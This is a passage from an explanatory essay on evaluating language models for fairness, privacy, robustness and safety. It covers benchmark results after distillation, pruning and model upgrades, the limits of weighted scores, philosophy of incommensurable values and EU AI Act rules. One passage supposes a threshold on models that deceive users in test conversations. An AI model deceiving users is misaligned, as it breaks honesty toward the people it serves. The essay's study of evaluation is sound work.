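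Scores for avoiding false statements and writing secure code had a correlation of 0.73, but this may be because larger and better-trained models do both well. The correlation doesn't show that training a model on secure code would make it more truthful.

The weak correlations are therefore a reason to give privacy its own test and threshold. They don't justify skipping the fairness test after private training, because such training often widened accuracy gaps in classifiers.

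### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

Comparing successive models from one company is closer to a before-and-after test. Deniz and colleagues compared two generations of models in each of seven families. The overall score, which averages all nine groups, rose in five families. The privacy score fell in six, although in Google's Gemini family it fell by only 0.2 points.

The largest fall was in OpenAI's privacy score, which is based on four tests. It dropped 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the overall score rose 3.8 points. A bank that looked only at the overall score would have missed the drop in privacy.

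| Privacy test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to disclose personal details | 98.8 | 97.5 | −1.3 |
| Agrees with people about what is private | 82.7 | 81.4 | −1.3 |
| Doesn't reproduce email addresses from a company's archive | 96.3 | 10.0 | −86.2 |
| Doesn't reproduce names, dates and places from court records | 86.7 | 88.5 | +1.8 |
| Average | 91.1 | 69.4 | −21.7 |

Almost the entire fall comes from one test, which uses emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails have long been public, and developers often include them in training data. GPT-5 gave out email addresses that GPT-4o withheld, which is a bad sign. But this doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at protecting personal information in general, since the two models are nearly equal on the other three tests. Work addresses often follow a pattern, so a more capable model may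 also have guessed some that it hadn't memorised.

The model that Deniz and colleagues list as GPT-5 was GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, while GPT-4o was the full model. Some of the difference between the two could therefore come from size rather than generation.

The choice of the older model matters in other families too. For Meta's Llama family, Deniz and colleagues report that the privacy score fell by 13.5 points from Llama 3.2-3B to a much larger Llama 4 model. If they had started from Llama 3.3-70B, it would have risen by 0.1 points, from 74.4 to 74.5. Their leaderboard also includes newer Google models than the ones in the comparison, and it shows privacy rising by 6.2 points from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 and by 1.4 points from the largest Gemma 3 model to the largest Gemma 4 model.

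Under one heading, Deniz and colleagues write that advancing capability "degrades privacy", but they then say that the exceptions point to particular choices about training and data. This milder claim fits their results better. Even if privacy scores fell with every new generation, that wouldn't identify the cause, because a company changes the data, model size and training method together when it builds a new generation.

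### One model before and after distillation

Distillation means training one model to imitate another model's answers. Companies use it to give a small model some of a large model's abilities. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1-8B with a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model that reasons at length before answering.

| Score | Llama 3.1-8B | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
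| Correct answers on altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Correct answers on unusual styles of text | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Handling harmful requests safely | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Privacy | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| Fairness | 65.7 | 59.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, because both versions started from the same model. The developers wanted better reasoning, but the model's robustness and safety scores fell sharply, while its privacy and fairness scores fell by only 5 or 6 points. A team that reran only its privacy test would have missed the larger drops.

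Deniz and colleagues think the cause is that the student was trained only on the teacher's text and never received corrections on its own text. In their view, this made it overconfident, so a small change in a question could flip its answer. They also compared how the original and distilled models internally represented 50 altered texts. The average similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.09 after this kind of distillation and 0.83 after another kind that includes corrections. This shows how much the model changed internally, but not that overconfidence caused the problem.

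The distilled model probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, which may explain part of the collapse. Most of the questions in the robustness tests have two or three possible answers, so guessing would score at least 33%. An adversary's alterations can push a model below that, but a change of style alone shouldn't bring it down to 10%. The researchers capped each response at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a model that has learned to reason at length may have run out of space before answering. Failing to answer is a real problem for a bank's chatbot, but it is a different problem from being fooled by an attacker.

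A Qwen model of the same size that also learned from DeepSeek-R1 did not show this collapse. It scored 65.6 on altered text, higher than the original Llama.

### Shrinking a model and testing it again

Companies also compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Compression is a convenient experiment because researchers can test the same model before and after.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, mostly with tests from *TRUSTLLM*. The models included six pruned versions of each of three models, made by setting the less important parameters to zero. Robustness fell in all 18 pruned versions, privacy fell in 15 and ethics in 14, while fairness rose in 12. So pruning usually lowered privacy and robustness together, even though privacy is almost unrelated to most other scores across the models in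 *aiXamine*. A bank that skipped the privacy test after pruning because of that weak correlation would usually have missed a drop in privacy.

The most extreme case was one pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B.

| Score | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.3 | 59.6 |
| Privacy | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| Robustness | 71.6 | 47.3 |
| Fairness | 36.0 | 72.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 55.3 |

The average fell by only four points because the fairness score doubled, but removing parameters is unlikely to have made the model fairer. Part of the fairness score depends on whether a model shows a preference when asked about subjective choices. A badly damaged model may show no preference because its answers have become more random, much as the noise added for strict privacy can make a classifier look fair. The jump to 72 also isn't typical of pruning, since the other five pruned versions of the same model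 had fairness scores between 32 and 46.

Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits, did much less harm. One method changed none of the four scores for Qwen2.5-7B by more than 1.4 points. The effects were less even in smaller models. In Llama 3.2-3B, the same method raised the fairness score from 43 to 60 but changed the ethics, privacy and robustness scores by no more than 3 points.

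Lin and colleagues also distilled Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B, and all four scores rose by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. They attribute the gains to a more trustworthy teacher, but that can't fully explain them, because the teacher scored lower than the undistilled student on robustness and fairness. Gains this small could also be partly due to chance. Still, the result is very different from the collapse in Llama, so a bank that knows only that its supplier distilled a model can't infer how the scores on other principles changed.

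In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested low-rank compression, which replaces each of the large tables that store a language model's parameters with two much thinner ones whose product is close to the original. For example, tables of 4,000 by 500 and 500 by 4,000, with 4 million entries in total, can replace a 4,000 by 4,000 table with 16 million entries.

Compressed models were no more likely to reveal their training data, but they were worse at protecting personal details that a user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. Both are privacy issues, so a single privacy score could have hidden the change. Fairness also declined in tests that compared income predictions across race, sex and age, while robustness generally improved. Pruning had nearly the opposite effects.

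The improvement in robustness depends on the metric. Asante and colleagues measured how far accuracy dropped when someone altered the text. Suppose compression lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 70% on ordinary text and from 60% to 50% on altered text. The drop from altering the text shrinks from 30 points to 20, so the model is more robust by this metric, although it is less accurate on altered text than before. The bank should look at both accuracies as well as the difference between them.

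None of these experiments fully separates the effects, but they all show that a company can change several scores while working on something else, such as the model's reasoning or running cost.

### Capability as a common cause

A model's general ability can affect many of its scores at once, which makes correlations across models hard to interpret. The Qwen3.5 models in *aiXamine* come from one family and differ mainly in parameter count.

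| Size | Privacy | Correct answers on altered text | Resisting adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 65.9 | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 98.6 |
| 9 | 52.7 | 66.1 | 98.8 |
| 27 | 48.4 | 69.8 | 99.5 |
| 35 | 54.0 | 68.1 | 98.7 |
| 122 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 99.2 |

Within this family, the correlation between privacy and correct answers on altered text is about −0.9. The larger models are more robust and less private. Llama 3 models show a similar pattern, but in Gemma 3 privacy falls and then rises as the models get larger. When researchers pool all the families, the correlation for privacy is weak because these patterns partly cancel and differences between companies hide the rest.

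Size probably affects both robustness and privacy in the Qwen models, so even the −0.9 doesn't mean that making one of them more robust would make it less private. A larger model handles altered text better and may also memorize more of its training text. Liang and colleagues found in 2022 that the most accurate models also reproduced the most copyrighted text word for word. To test whether robustness itself reduces privacy, researchers would have to compare models of similar ability or, better, change one property of a single model.

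### How much the tests cover

A low correlation can also mean that a test measures its principle badly. If a score contains a lot of random error, its correlation with anything else shrinks:

measured r ≈ true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't error. If two scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.4 between them would be measured as about 0.25.

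The privacy score in *aiXamine* may have this problem, since its four tests can rank models very differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scores 98 for protecting details in court records but 30 for protecting email addresses, while DeepSeek-R1 scores 82 and 90. When tests conflict like this, their average is unlikely to correlate with a safety score. We can't conclude much from a score's lack of correlation with other scores unless it has convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same thing correlate with each other.

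Results also vary within other groups of tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 91% of the harmless requests in one test and 20% in another, and both tests count toward the same score. For resisting adversarial prompts, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points. All the tests are in English, and the researchers ran most prompts only once per model.

The fairness group covers stereotypes, gendered language, predictions about income, and whether a model favours particular ideologies or lifestyles. None of these measures whether the bank's chatbot gives equally good advice to groups A and B. The bank would need its own questions to test that, written in the words its customers use.

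The models are also out of date. Most of the commercial ones were smaller versions sold in late 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. There is no reason to expect newer models to get the same scores, and the correlations could also change if companies start training for privacy as deliberately as they now train for refusals. Whichever models are tested, a correlation between two scores doesn't show how changing one would affect the other.

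### What developers publish about their own models

It would help if developers reported fairness and privacy results alongside safety results each time they released a model. Many already publish a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran. Stanford HAI reviewed what developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all gave results on common capability tests. On nine common tests of safety and responsibility, most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two.

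One of the nine tests measures fairness, using the same set of questions about social groups that Liang and colleagues used. None is mainly a test of privacy, so a company could report results on all nine and still give buyers nothing to compare on privacy. Stanford HAI notes that companies run internal tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. It also concludes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness or privacy over time.

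Part of the reason is that fairness depends on how a model is used. A metric that suits a hiring tool may be useless in a hospital, whereas almost every chatbot should refuse the same dangerous requests. This reason applies less to privacy, because a test of whether a model reveals personal data from its training would be relevant to most buyers.

These reports date from around the end of 2025, and newer system cards may include more. Until developers publish comparable privacy and fairness scores for each version of a model, the bank will have to run those tests itself and repeat them whenever its supplier updates the model.

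## Whether separate results can be combined into one verdict

After testing, the bank has a separate score for each principle, such as fairness or privacy, and someone must still decide whether to use the model. The obvious method is to calculate a weighted sum, multiplying each score by a weight that reflects the principle's importance, and choose the model with the highest total. If this works, specialists can test each principle separately, and the scores only need to be combined at the end.

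Combining separate results into one verdict may fail even if no intervention for one principle changes the score on another. How much a better score on one principle matters can still depend on the scores on the others, so it may matter a lot in some models and very little in others.

### When scores can be added

Decision analysts, who study choices between options that differ in several respects, have worked out when a sum gives the right ranking. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook calls the main condition mutual preferential independence. It means, as *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains, that trade-offs among any of the attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. For example, how much privacy the bank would give up for a smaller accuracy gap must not depend on how secure the model is. With at least three principles and a few technical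 conditions, the bank can then rank models by

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

where each x is a score and each function v converts that score into its worth.

The condition fails when disclosure is useful only to people who can act on it. Suppose the bank can give refused applicants brief or full reasons, and the full reasons reveal a little about other customers. The scores are invented and out of 5.

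| | Privacy | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Brief reasons | 4 | 1 |
| Full reasons | 3 | 4 |

If the bank has an appeals desk, applicants can use full reasons to get mistakes corrected, and the bank might sensibly accept the loss of privacy. If nobody at the bank can overrule the model, full reasons help applicants very little, so brief ones are better. Now let a be the bank's accountability score, which is high with an appeals desk and low without one. A weighted sum prefers full reasons by

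(3w₁ + 4w₂ + w₃a) − (4w₁ + w₂ + w₃a) = 3w₂ − w₁

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on privacy, disclosure and accountability. The accountability score cancels out, so the sum recommends the same option with or without an appeals desk, whatever the weights. Converting the scores with the functions v wouldn't help, because the accountability term would still cancel.

The bank could make its scores addable again by replacing those for disclosure and accountability with one measure, such as the share of wrongful refusals that applicants manage to reverse. But a specialist in disclosure couldn't calculate that measure alone, so the bank can add its scores only after considering the two principles together.

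Even when the condition holds, the bank can't simply add raw scores. For an attacker who accepts false alarms 1% of the time, lowering ε from 12 to 8 leaves the guaranteed limit on how many training records the attacker can identify at 100%. Lowering ε from 4 to 1 cuts that limit from 55% to 2.7%. In a sum that weights every unit of ε equally, the first change would count as the larger improvement, because it lowers ε by four units rather than three.

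A correct ranking also doesn't show how much better one model is than another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published analyses justify adding scores by citing preferential independence, without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference. If three models have totals of 60, 70 and 71, the bank may be justified in ranking them but not in concluding that the last two are nearly equal.

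### Whether moral reasons add up

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about reasons. They often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In James Rachels's example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown. Their conduct seems equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

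Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such arguments assume each factor makes a separate contribution to the moral status of an act. If factors can interact, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still make a difference in others. The bank would make the same mistake if it saw no benefit from giving full reasons to applicants who couldn't appeal and concluded that disclosure never matters.

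In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) notes that additivity also rules out "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown argues that additivity is a significant claim only where, roughly, parts and wholes can exist independently. A model's privacy can't exist without the model, so the practical condition about trade-offs may be more useful to the bank than the philosophical thesis of additivity.

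Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another, a view called holism about reasons. If an object looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Similarly, a detailed explanation counts in favour of a loan model but may count against a fraud detector, because it shows fraudsters how to avoid detection. A fixed positive weight on explanation would be wrong for the fraud detector.

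The best defence of stable weights draws on the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed a list of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. Each duty always counts in favour of the act that fulfils it, even when another duty outweighs it. A follower of Ross could say that the basic duty in the loan example was to correct wrongful refusals, and that disclosure was only a way to fulfil it. On this view, the duty matters just as much when nobody can appeal, but disclosure no longer helps to fulfil it.

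This is a good reply to Dancy's examples, but it doesn't justify the weighted sum. Ross gave the duties no fixed weights and left the balance between them to judgement in each case. The bank's metrics are also mostly proxies for what it owes people, and how useful a proxy is depends on the circumstances, even if the underlying duty never changes.

The bank can often avoid the problem by choosing weights for a particular decision. If every model it is considering would have the same appeals desk, the desk can't make disclosure worth more for one model than for another. The bank should reconsider the weights if it closes the desk or uses the model for something else.

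### Weighted scores and thresholds

Different ways of combining scores can lead to different verdicts, even when the scores are good. Van de Poel illustrates a conflict between privacy and explainability with NarxCare, an American tool that estimates patients' risk of misusing opioids. It gave one woman a high risk score, probably because of medicine for her pets, and she was refused painkillers. A more explainable system might have exposed the mistake, but it might also have intruded on people's privacy.

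He then scores three possible designs on both values, giving privacy a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2. The last two columns of the table below extend the example.

| Design | Privacy | Explainability | Total with weights 3 and 2 | Total with equal weights | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

Van de Poel's weights choose A, and equal weights choose C. A minimum score of 3 on each value leaves only B.

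If w is privacy's share of the total weight, A scores 1 + 4w and C scores 5 − 3w, so A beats C when w is above 4/7, or about 57%. With weights of 3 and 2, w is 60%. Moving four percentage points from privacy to explainability would therefore reverse the decision, and few boards could justify giving privacy 60% rather than 56%.

No weights give B the highest score. B always scores 3, while A scores more than 3 when w is above 50% and C does when w is below 67%, so at least one of them always scores higher than B. Yet B is on the Pareto frontier, since each of the other designs is worse than B on one of the two values. A team that compared only weighted sums of these scores would never choose B, the most balanced design.

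The totals also depend on the scale. If the team doubled the explainability scores by marking them out of 10, C would win by 26 to 19 with the original weights. Van de Poel gives this as one reason to doubt that calculating is more objective than other methods.

Thresholds also have problems. Somebody has to set them, and several options may pass, or none. They also ignore how far an option falls short. If the minimum score on each principle is 3, a design that scores 5 and 2.9 fails while one that scores 3 and 3 passes, so a small measurement error can decide the outcome.

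But being able to reject every option is also the main advantage of thresholds. Suppose the bank in the hypothetical experiment requires an accuracy gap of at most 7 points and an ε of at most 1. All four versions fail, because the two private ones had gaps of 9 and 10 points and the other two had no privacy guarantee. A weighted sum would have picked one of them anyway, because some option always has the highest total.

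A threshold also lets one kind of test block a release. Suppose a developer requires a language model to deceive users in fewer than 1% of test conversations. A model that deceived users in 3% would not be released, no matter how well it scored on privacy and fairness.

### How much the weights matter for real models

Deniz and colleagues scored 121 language models on nine groups of tests and checked how much the ranking depends on priorities. They ranked the 15 models with the highest average scores under six sets of weights, each designed for a different user. The healthcare weights, for example, emphasise privacy, safety and avoiding false statements, while the coding-assistant weights emphasise secure code and resistance to attacks.

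| Priorities | Highest total | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | GPT-5 mini, 81.8 | Gemini 3 Flash, 80.6 |
| Healthcare | Claude Haiku 4.5, 81.6 | GPT-5 mini, 81.2 |
| Coding assistant | GPT-5 mini, 82.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 79.8 |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 Flash, 83.5 | GPT-5 mini, 82.1 |
| Content moderation | GPT-5 mini, 86.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 85.4 |
| Research | GPT-4o, 80.3 | Gemini 3 Flash, 78.2 |

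Four different models came first, depending on the set of priorities. Switching from one set to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o moved the most, from first for research to 14th for coding, because it had the best privacy score but was poor at resisting adversarial prompts. GPT-5 mini never fell below third.

Deniz and colleagues chose the six sets of weights themselves, so they also tried 10,000 random sets. Eight models came first at least once, but the four leaders under equal weights together accounted for 82% of first places. The full ranking stayed fairly close to the ranking under equal weights, with roughly one pair of models in nine changing order.

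The weights therefore matter most among the best models, whose totals are close. Under equal weights, the first and fifteenth models are only 6.8 points apart. A bank could draw up a shortlist with almost any reasonable weights, but it shouldn't use the same totals to choose the winner.

Small changes in a threshold matter just as much at the top. Four of the 15 models score at least 65 in every group of tests. Only one, Google's Gemma 4 26B, scores at least 70 in every group, and none scores at least 71. Gemma never ranked higher than fourth under any of the six sets of weights. Like design B, it has no very bad score, but that does little to raise a weighted total.

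### Values without a common scale

This difficulty is more serious if there are no correct weights for the bank to find. Many philosophers think that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents several versions of this idea, which have different consequences for the bank.

One version is "trumping", in which even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A weaker version says that enough of one value outweighs any amount of the other. Neither makes a decision impossible. If privacy trumped fairness, the bank would choose the most private model and use fairness only to break ties. But the bank couldn't express this priority with ordinary weights, because with weights a big enough gain in fairness would outweigh a small loss of privacy.

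Another version denies that there is always a correct ranking. Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, who would be equally successful in either. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career would clearly beat the musical one, and it doesn't. The bank may be in the same position with its two remaining versions. One has an accuracy gap of 2 points and no privacy guarantee, and the other has a gap of 9 points and an ε of 1. Reducing the first gap to 1.9 would improve that version without settling the choice.

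Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague here, just as "heap" is vague. Ruth Chang thinks the options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Donald Regan thinks that in every case either one option is better or the two are exactly equal. If he is right, people who see no answer have failed to find it. The bank doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because on all three views a careful board might be unable to identify the right weights.

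In *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, Boot (2020) argues that the bank can't solve the problem by meeting in the middle. In a story from the Bible, Ephron asks Abraham for 400 pieces of silver for some land. If Abraham offered 300, they could split the difference at 350, because both prices are in silver. No amount of privacy equals a given amount of fairness, so there is no midpoint between them, and any compromise will be partly arbitrary. Boot thinks democratic deliberation can make a compromise legitimate but not uniquely right.

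Even if weighing principles is partly arbitrary, some comparisons have clear answers. Boot compares an egalitarian policy with a series of others that produce more and more total welfare but distribute it less equally. Some of these produce so much welfare that they are better than the egalitarian policy, and some produce so little that they are worse. Only the policies in between are hard to judge. Similarly, the bank's board might be sure that privacy deserves between 40% and 70% of the weight without being able to narrow it further. Of the three designs, A comes out best at some weights in that range and C at others, so the board could defend either.

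### Treating the principles as voters

If the bank can't compare the size of a gain in privacy with that of a gain in fairness, it might only rank the models on each principle and choose by majority. Suppose the ranking of three models, from best to worst, is P, Q, R on fairness, Q, R, P on privacy, and R, P, Q on security. P beats Q on two of the three principles, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so there is no overall winner.

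Van de Poel argues that a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow applies to combining rankings of models on separate principles. With at least three models, no method of combining the rankings into a consistent overall ranking can meet all four of the following modest conditions. The method must work for any set of rankings. If model P ranks above model Q on every principle, P must also rank above Q overall. The overall order of P and Q must depend only on how those two models rank against each other on each principle. And no single principle may always decide the overall ranking.

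Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out combining scores, because scores contain more information than rankings. But to use this information, the bank must say how a gain on one principle compares with a loss on another, and someone who thinks the principles are incommensurable will doubt that it can. The theorem therefore leaves the bank with a choice between making comparisons it may be unable to justify and doing without a complete ranking.

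### Asking the public

The bank could ask the people its decisions affect to supply the weights. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, surveyed 1,099 German adults about AI that looks for tax fraud. They showed each person eight versions of the system, each with a tick or a cross for seven properties, and asked them to rate each version from 1 to 7. From these ratings they estimated how much each property added to a version's rating.

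On average, the weights were fairly even. Accountability added 0.80 points; fairness, privacy and security added 0.66 each; accuracy added 0.64; and explainability added 0.57. Letting the system work without human supervision added only 0.32. If the bank's customers felt the same way, near-equal weights would look reasonable.

However, the averages hide five quite different groups. About 15% of the respondents cared mainly about privacy, security and accountability, and another 15% cared much more about fairness and accuracy. Another 14% cared about little except keeping a human in control, and 24% were largely indifferent. The largest group, 31%, valued all the properties about equally.

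Even this largest group may not have been adding up separate values. Its members gave an average rating of 6.3 to the one system with all seven properties and about 2 to each of the others, which had three on average. If each property added a fixed number of points, the four extra properties would add 4.3 points, or about 1.1 each, and a system with none would be rated about −1, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. These people may have treated the properties as a package and rejected any system that lacked part of it. The survey can't prove this, because it used a fractional design of eight systems, which mixes the effects of single properties with those of combinations.

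People's priorities also change with the situation. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on mortgages, hiring, medical insurance and prison sentences. Participants chose how much of one problem to accept to reduce another. For example, they weighed less bias against a lower risk of an employee discovering that a person's sensitive data had been used to train the system.

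| Setting | Sensitive fact at risk | More popular priority |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Belonging to a minority | Privacy, 60% |
| Medical insurance | Mental health problems | Privacy, 54% |
| Hiring | Criminal record | Fairness, 76% |
| Prison sentences | Wealth | Fairness, 63% |

These differences between settings were statistically significant, and so were the differences in a similar choice about revealing the make-up of the whole training dataset. The other six trade-offs showed no significant difference. A bank that took its weights from the hiring results would put fairness ahead of privacy, even though most people asked about mortgages put privacy first.

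The setting may not be the only cause, because the sensitive fact also changed. Some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records, so they had little reason to keep that fact secret. This is more evidence against giving "privacy" a fixed weight, since people seem to care about who learns what.

Participants also didn't treat the principles as separate. Many described leaks, inaccurate results and vulnerability to manipulation as forms of unfairness. If the bank's customers think the same way, a weighted sum of separate fairness, privacy and security scores could count one concern several times.

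Surveys can't determine what the bank owes people either. In the mortgage setting, 75% of participants chose accuracy over fairness, even though it meant accepting moderate or strong bias. A majority's willingness to accept bias is a poor justification to offer the people whom the bias harms. The wording may also have affected the answers. Bosri and colleagues described bias as favouring one group, and some participants said that favouring a group was better than marginalising one, although the outcome can be the same.

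### Keeping conflicting metrics side by side

Dai and Xiao think developers should stop trying to make their metrics agree. They argue that conflicting metrics often represent the views of different people, so removing one to get a consistent set excludes the people who hold that view. If the bank dropped the false positive rate because it conflicts with two other fairness metrics, it would also ignore the concerns of people who think that rate matters most.

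They add that a concept like fairness may have no single definition. They cite Wittgenstein's observation that games have no one feature in common, only overlapping similarities. If fairness is like this, each metric measures part of it, and the bank would learn more from several conflicting metrics than from a single one.

Their practical argument is that a model trained on several conflicting goals has less opportunity to exploit the weaknesses of any one metric. The evidence is less convincing. They cite an experiment in which a method called PCGrad helped a model learn to label objects in pictures and estimate distances at the same time. But PCGrad works by removing the part of each task's training signal that conflicts with the other, so its success is a poor argument for leaving conflicts in place. Neither task is an ethical goal, either.

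The arguments about different views and incomplete definitions are good reasons for the bank to measure and report several kinds of fairness, but they don't help it much in deciding whether to release a model. If the metrics are mathematically incompatible, every model will fail at least one, and a bank that wants to release a model can always point to the ones it passed. Dai and Xiao propose tolerance bands, which would specify how much inconsistency is acceptable, and records of the values behind each metric. But a tolerance band is a kind of threshold, so someone still has to decide where to set it.

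Keeping every measure can also distort a combined score. If the bank gave equal weight to every measure that Rismani and colleagues collected, fairness would count more than three times as much as privacy because researchers had published more measures of it.

### Choosing without a single score

Van de Poel describes six ways of handling a conflict between values. Three assume the values are comparable in some way. Cost-benefit analysis converts everything into money. Direct trade-offs specify how much of one value is worth giving up for a certain amount of another. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, which would be B among the three designs. This assumes that a 3 for privacy is as good as a 3 for explainability.

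The others aren't meant to find a single best option. Designers can set thresholds, judge what each value requires in the case at hand, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. Van de Poel recommends combining methods, since each has weaknesses.

Judgement can show that the conflict comes from how the designers defined a value. For instance, explaining decisions may conflict with privacy defined as secrecy but not with privacy defined as control over one's own data. But the bank could then weaken a principle's definition just enough for its favourite model to pass. One safeguard is to ask the people protected by the original definition whether the new one still protects them.

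A new design can remove a conflict without weakening any principle, as when the hospitals that trained a model together used encryption instead of noise. But such a design may not exist. Van de Poel also warns about technological fixes. A bank, for example, could spend a year improving its explanations when applicants needed an appeals desk.

The bank might sensibly start with thresholds for harms it considers unacceptable, such as a large gap in wrongful refusals. If no model passes, it should look for a better design and meanwhile keep its current way of making loans, provided that is not worse. If several models pass, it can calculate weighted totals with each set of weights the board considers reasonable. If the same model wins every time, the choice is easy. If the winner depends on the weights, the board has to choose between the leading models itself and give its reasons to the people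 affected.

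## What laws, standards and development teams do now

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require banks in the EU to write down, at least for regulators, their reasons for choosing between models. The Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it lists the requirements for high-risk systems one by one: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

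Fairness and privacy have no article of their own on this list. Both are covered by a general duty to manage risks to people's fundamental rights, and fairness is also covered by the rules on biased data. Most of the EU's privacy rules, however, are in a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation, so responsibility for the conflict between private training and reducing the accuracy gap is partly split between two laws.

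### Combined requirements in Article 9

The rules on risk management come closest to requiring joint testing. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text as of July 2026, a provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and keep reviewing this work for as long as the system exists. (The provider is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under their own name, so a bank that builds its own loan model is one.)

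Paragraph 4 requires these measures to give "due consideration to the effects and possible interaction" of applying the Act's requirements together, while striking an appropriate balance. This rules out treating each requirement in isolation. But considering an interaction is much easier than measuring it. In the invented two-by-two experiment, private training removed most of the benefit of the fairness correction, which the bank couldn't have discovered through discussion.

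The paragraph also covers only interactions between the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, so, read literally, it might not cover private training that a bank adopts to comply with data protection law. A sensible bank would include it anyway, because privacy and freedom from discrimination are both fundamental rights, and the bank has to manage risks to each.

Paragraph 5 combines separate and joint judgement. The risk that remains from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall remaining risk. Suppose the bank identifies five hazards, such as wrongful refusals and leaked records, and accepts each one because it would seriously harm only 2% of customers a year. If the hazards strike independently, the share of customers who suffer at least one is

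1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If all five hazards affect the same customers, only 2% of customers are harmed, but each of them suffers five harms. The bank can't tell from five separate reports which of these is happening. To judge the overall risk, it has to find out who is exposed to each hazard. It needed to measure privacy leakage for each group for the same reason.

The provider must also set metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before release. This makes it harder to pick whichever fairness metric the finished model passes. The Act lets the provider choose the thresholds, so one bank could allow a gap of 2 points in wrongful refusals and another a gap of 7, and each would have to defend its choice.

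### A record that regulators can read

Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the provider's technical documentation must include any decision about a trade-off in the technical solutions chosen to meet the requirements. For example, the bank would have to record that it gave up some robustness to make its model easier to explain.

Other items in the file would expose the bank's earlier mistakes. The provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system, which is close to justifying their construct validity. A team that used the accuracy gap as a proxy for wrongful refusals would struggle to do this. The file must also identify the system's version and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector could then compare the dates and spot a fairness result that was older than the privacy team's last retraining.

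The documentation is for national authorities and any outside assessor the law requires. Refused applicants have no general right to read it. Credit scoring does not currently involve an outside assessor. Of the uses listed in the same annex of the Act, only biometric systems do, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The bank therefore judges for itself whether the remaining risks are acceptable, though an authority may later disagree.

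The amendments allow small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, to use a simplified documentation form that the Commission must produce. If that form leaves out the details of trade-offs, regulators will learn less about the way many smaller providers made those trade-offs.

Another amendment lets an organisation that uses a high-risk system refer to its data protection assessment, or include parts of it, in its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. This saves work and puts both subjects in one file. But if the data protection and fairness teams assessed different versions of a model, the file would combine results that don't apply to the same version.

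In one respect, the amendments allow requirements to be judged more separately. A high-risk system that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and meets certain conditions in it, now counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This avoids a second check of the same security measures, but it's still necessary to find out whether those measures made membership inference easier, as adversarial training often does.

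### Using ethnicity data to look for bias

To measure a gap between ethnic groups, the bank needs to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity. EU law treats ethnicity, health, religion and several other facts as special categories of personal data, which organisations may use only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not special categories, so the bank can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

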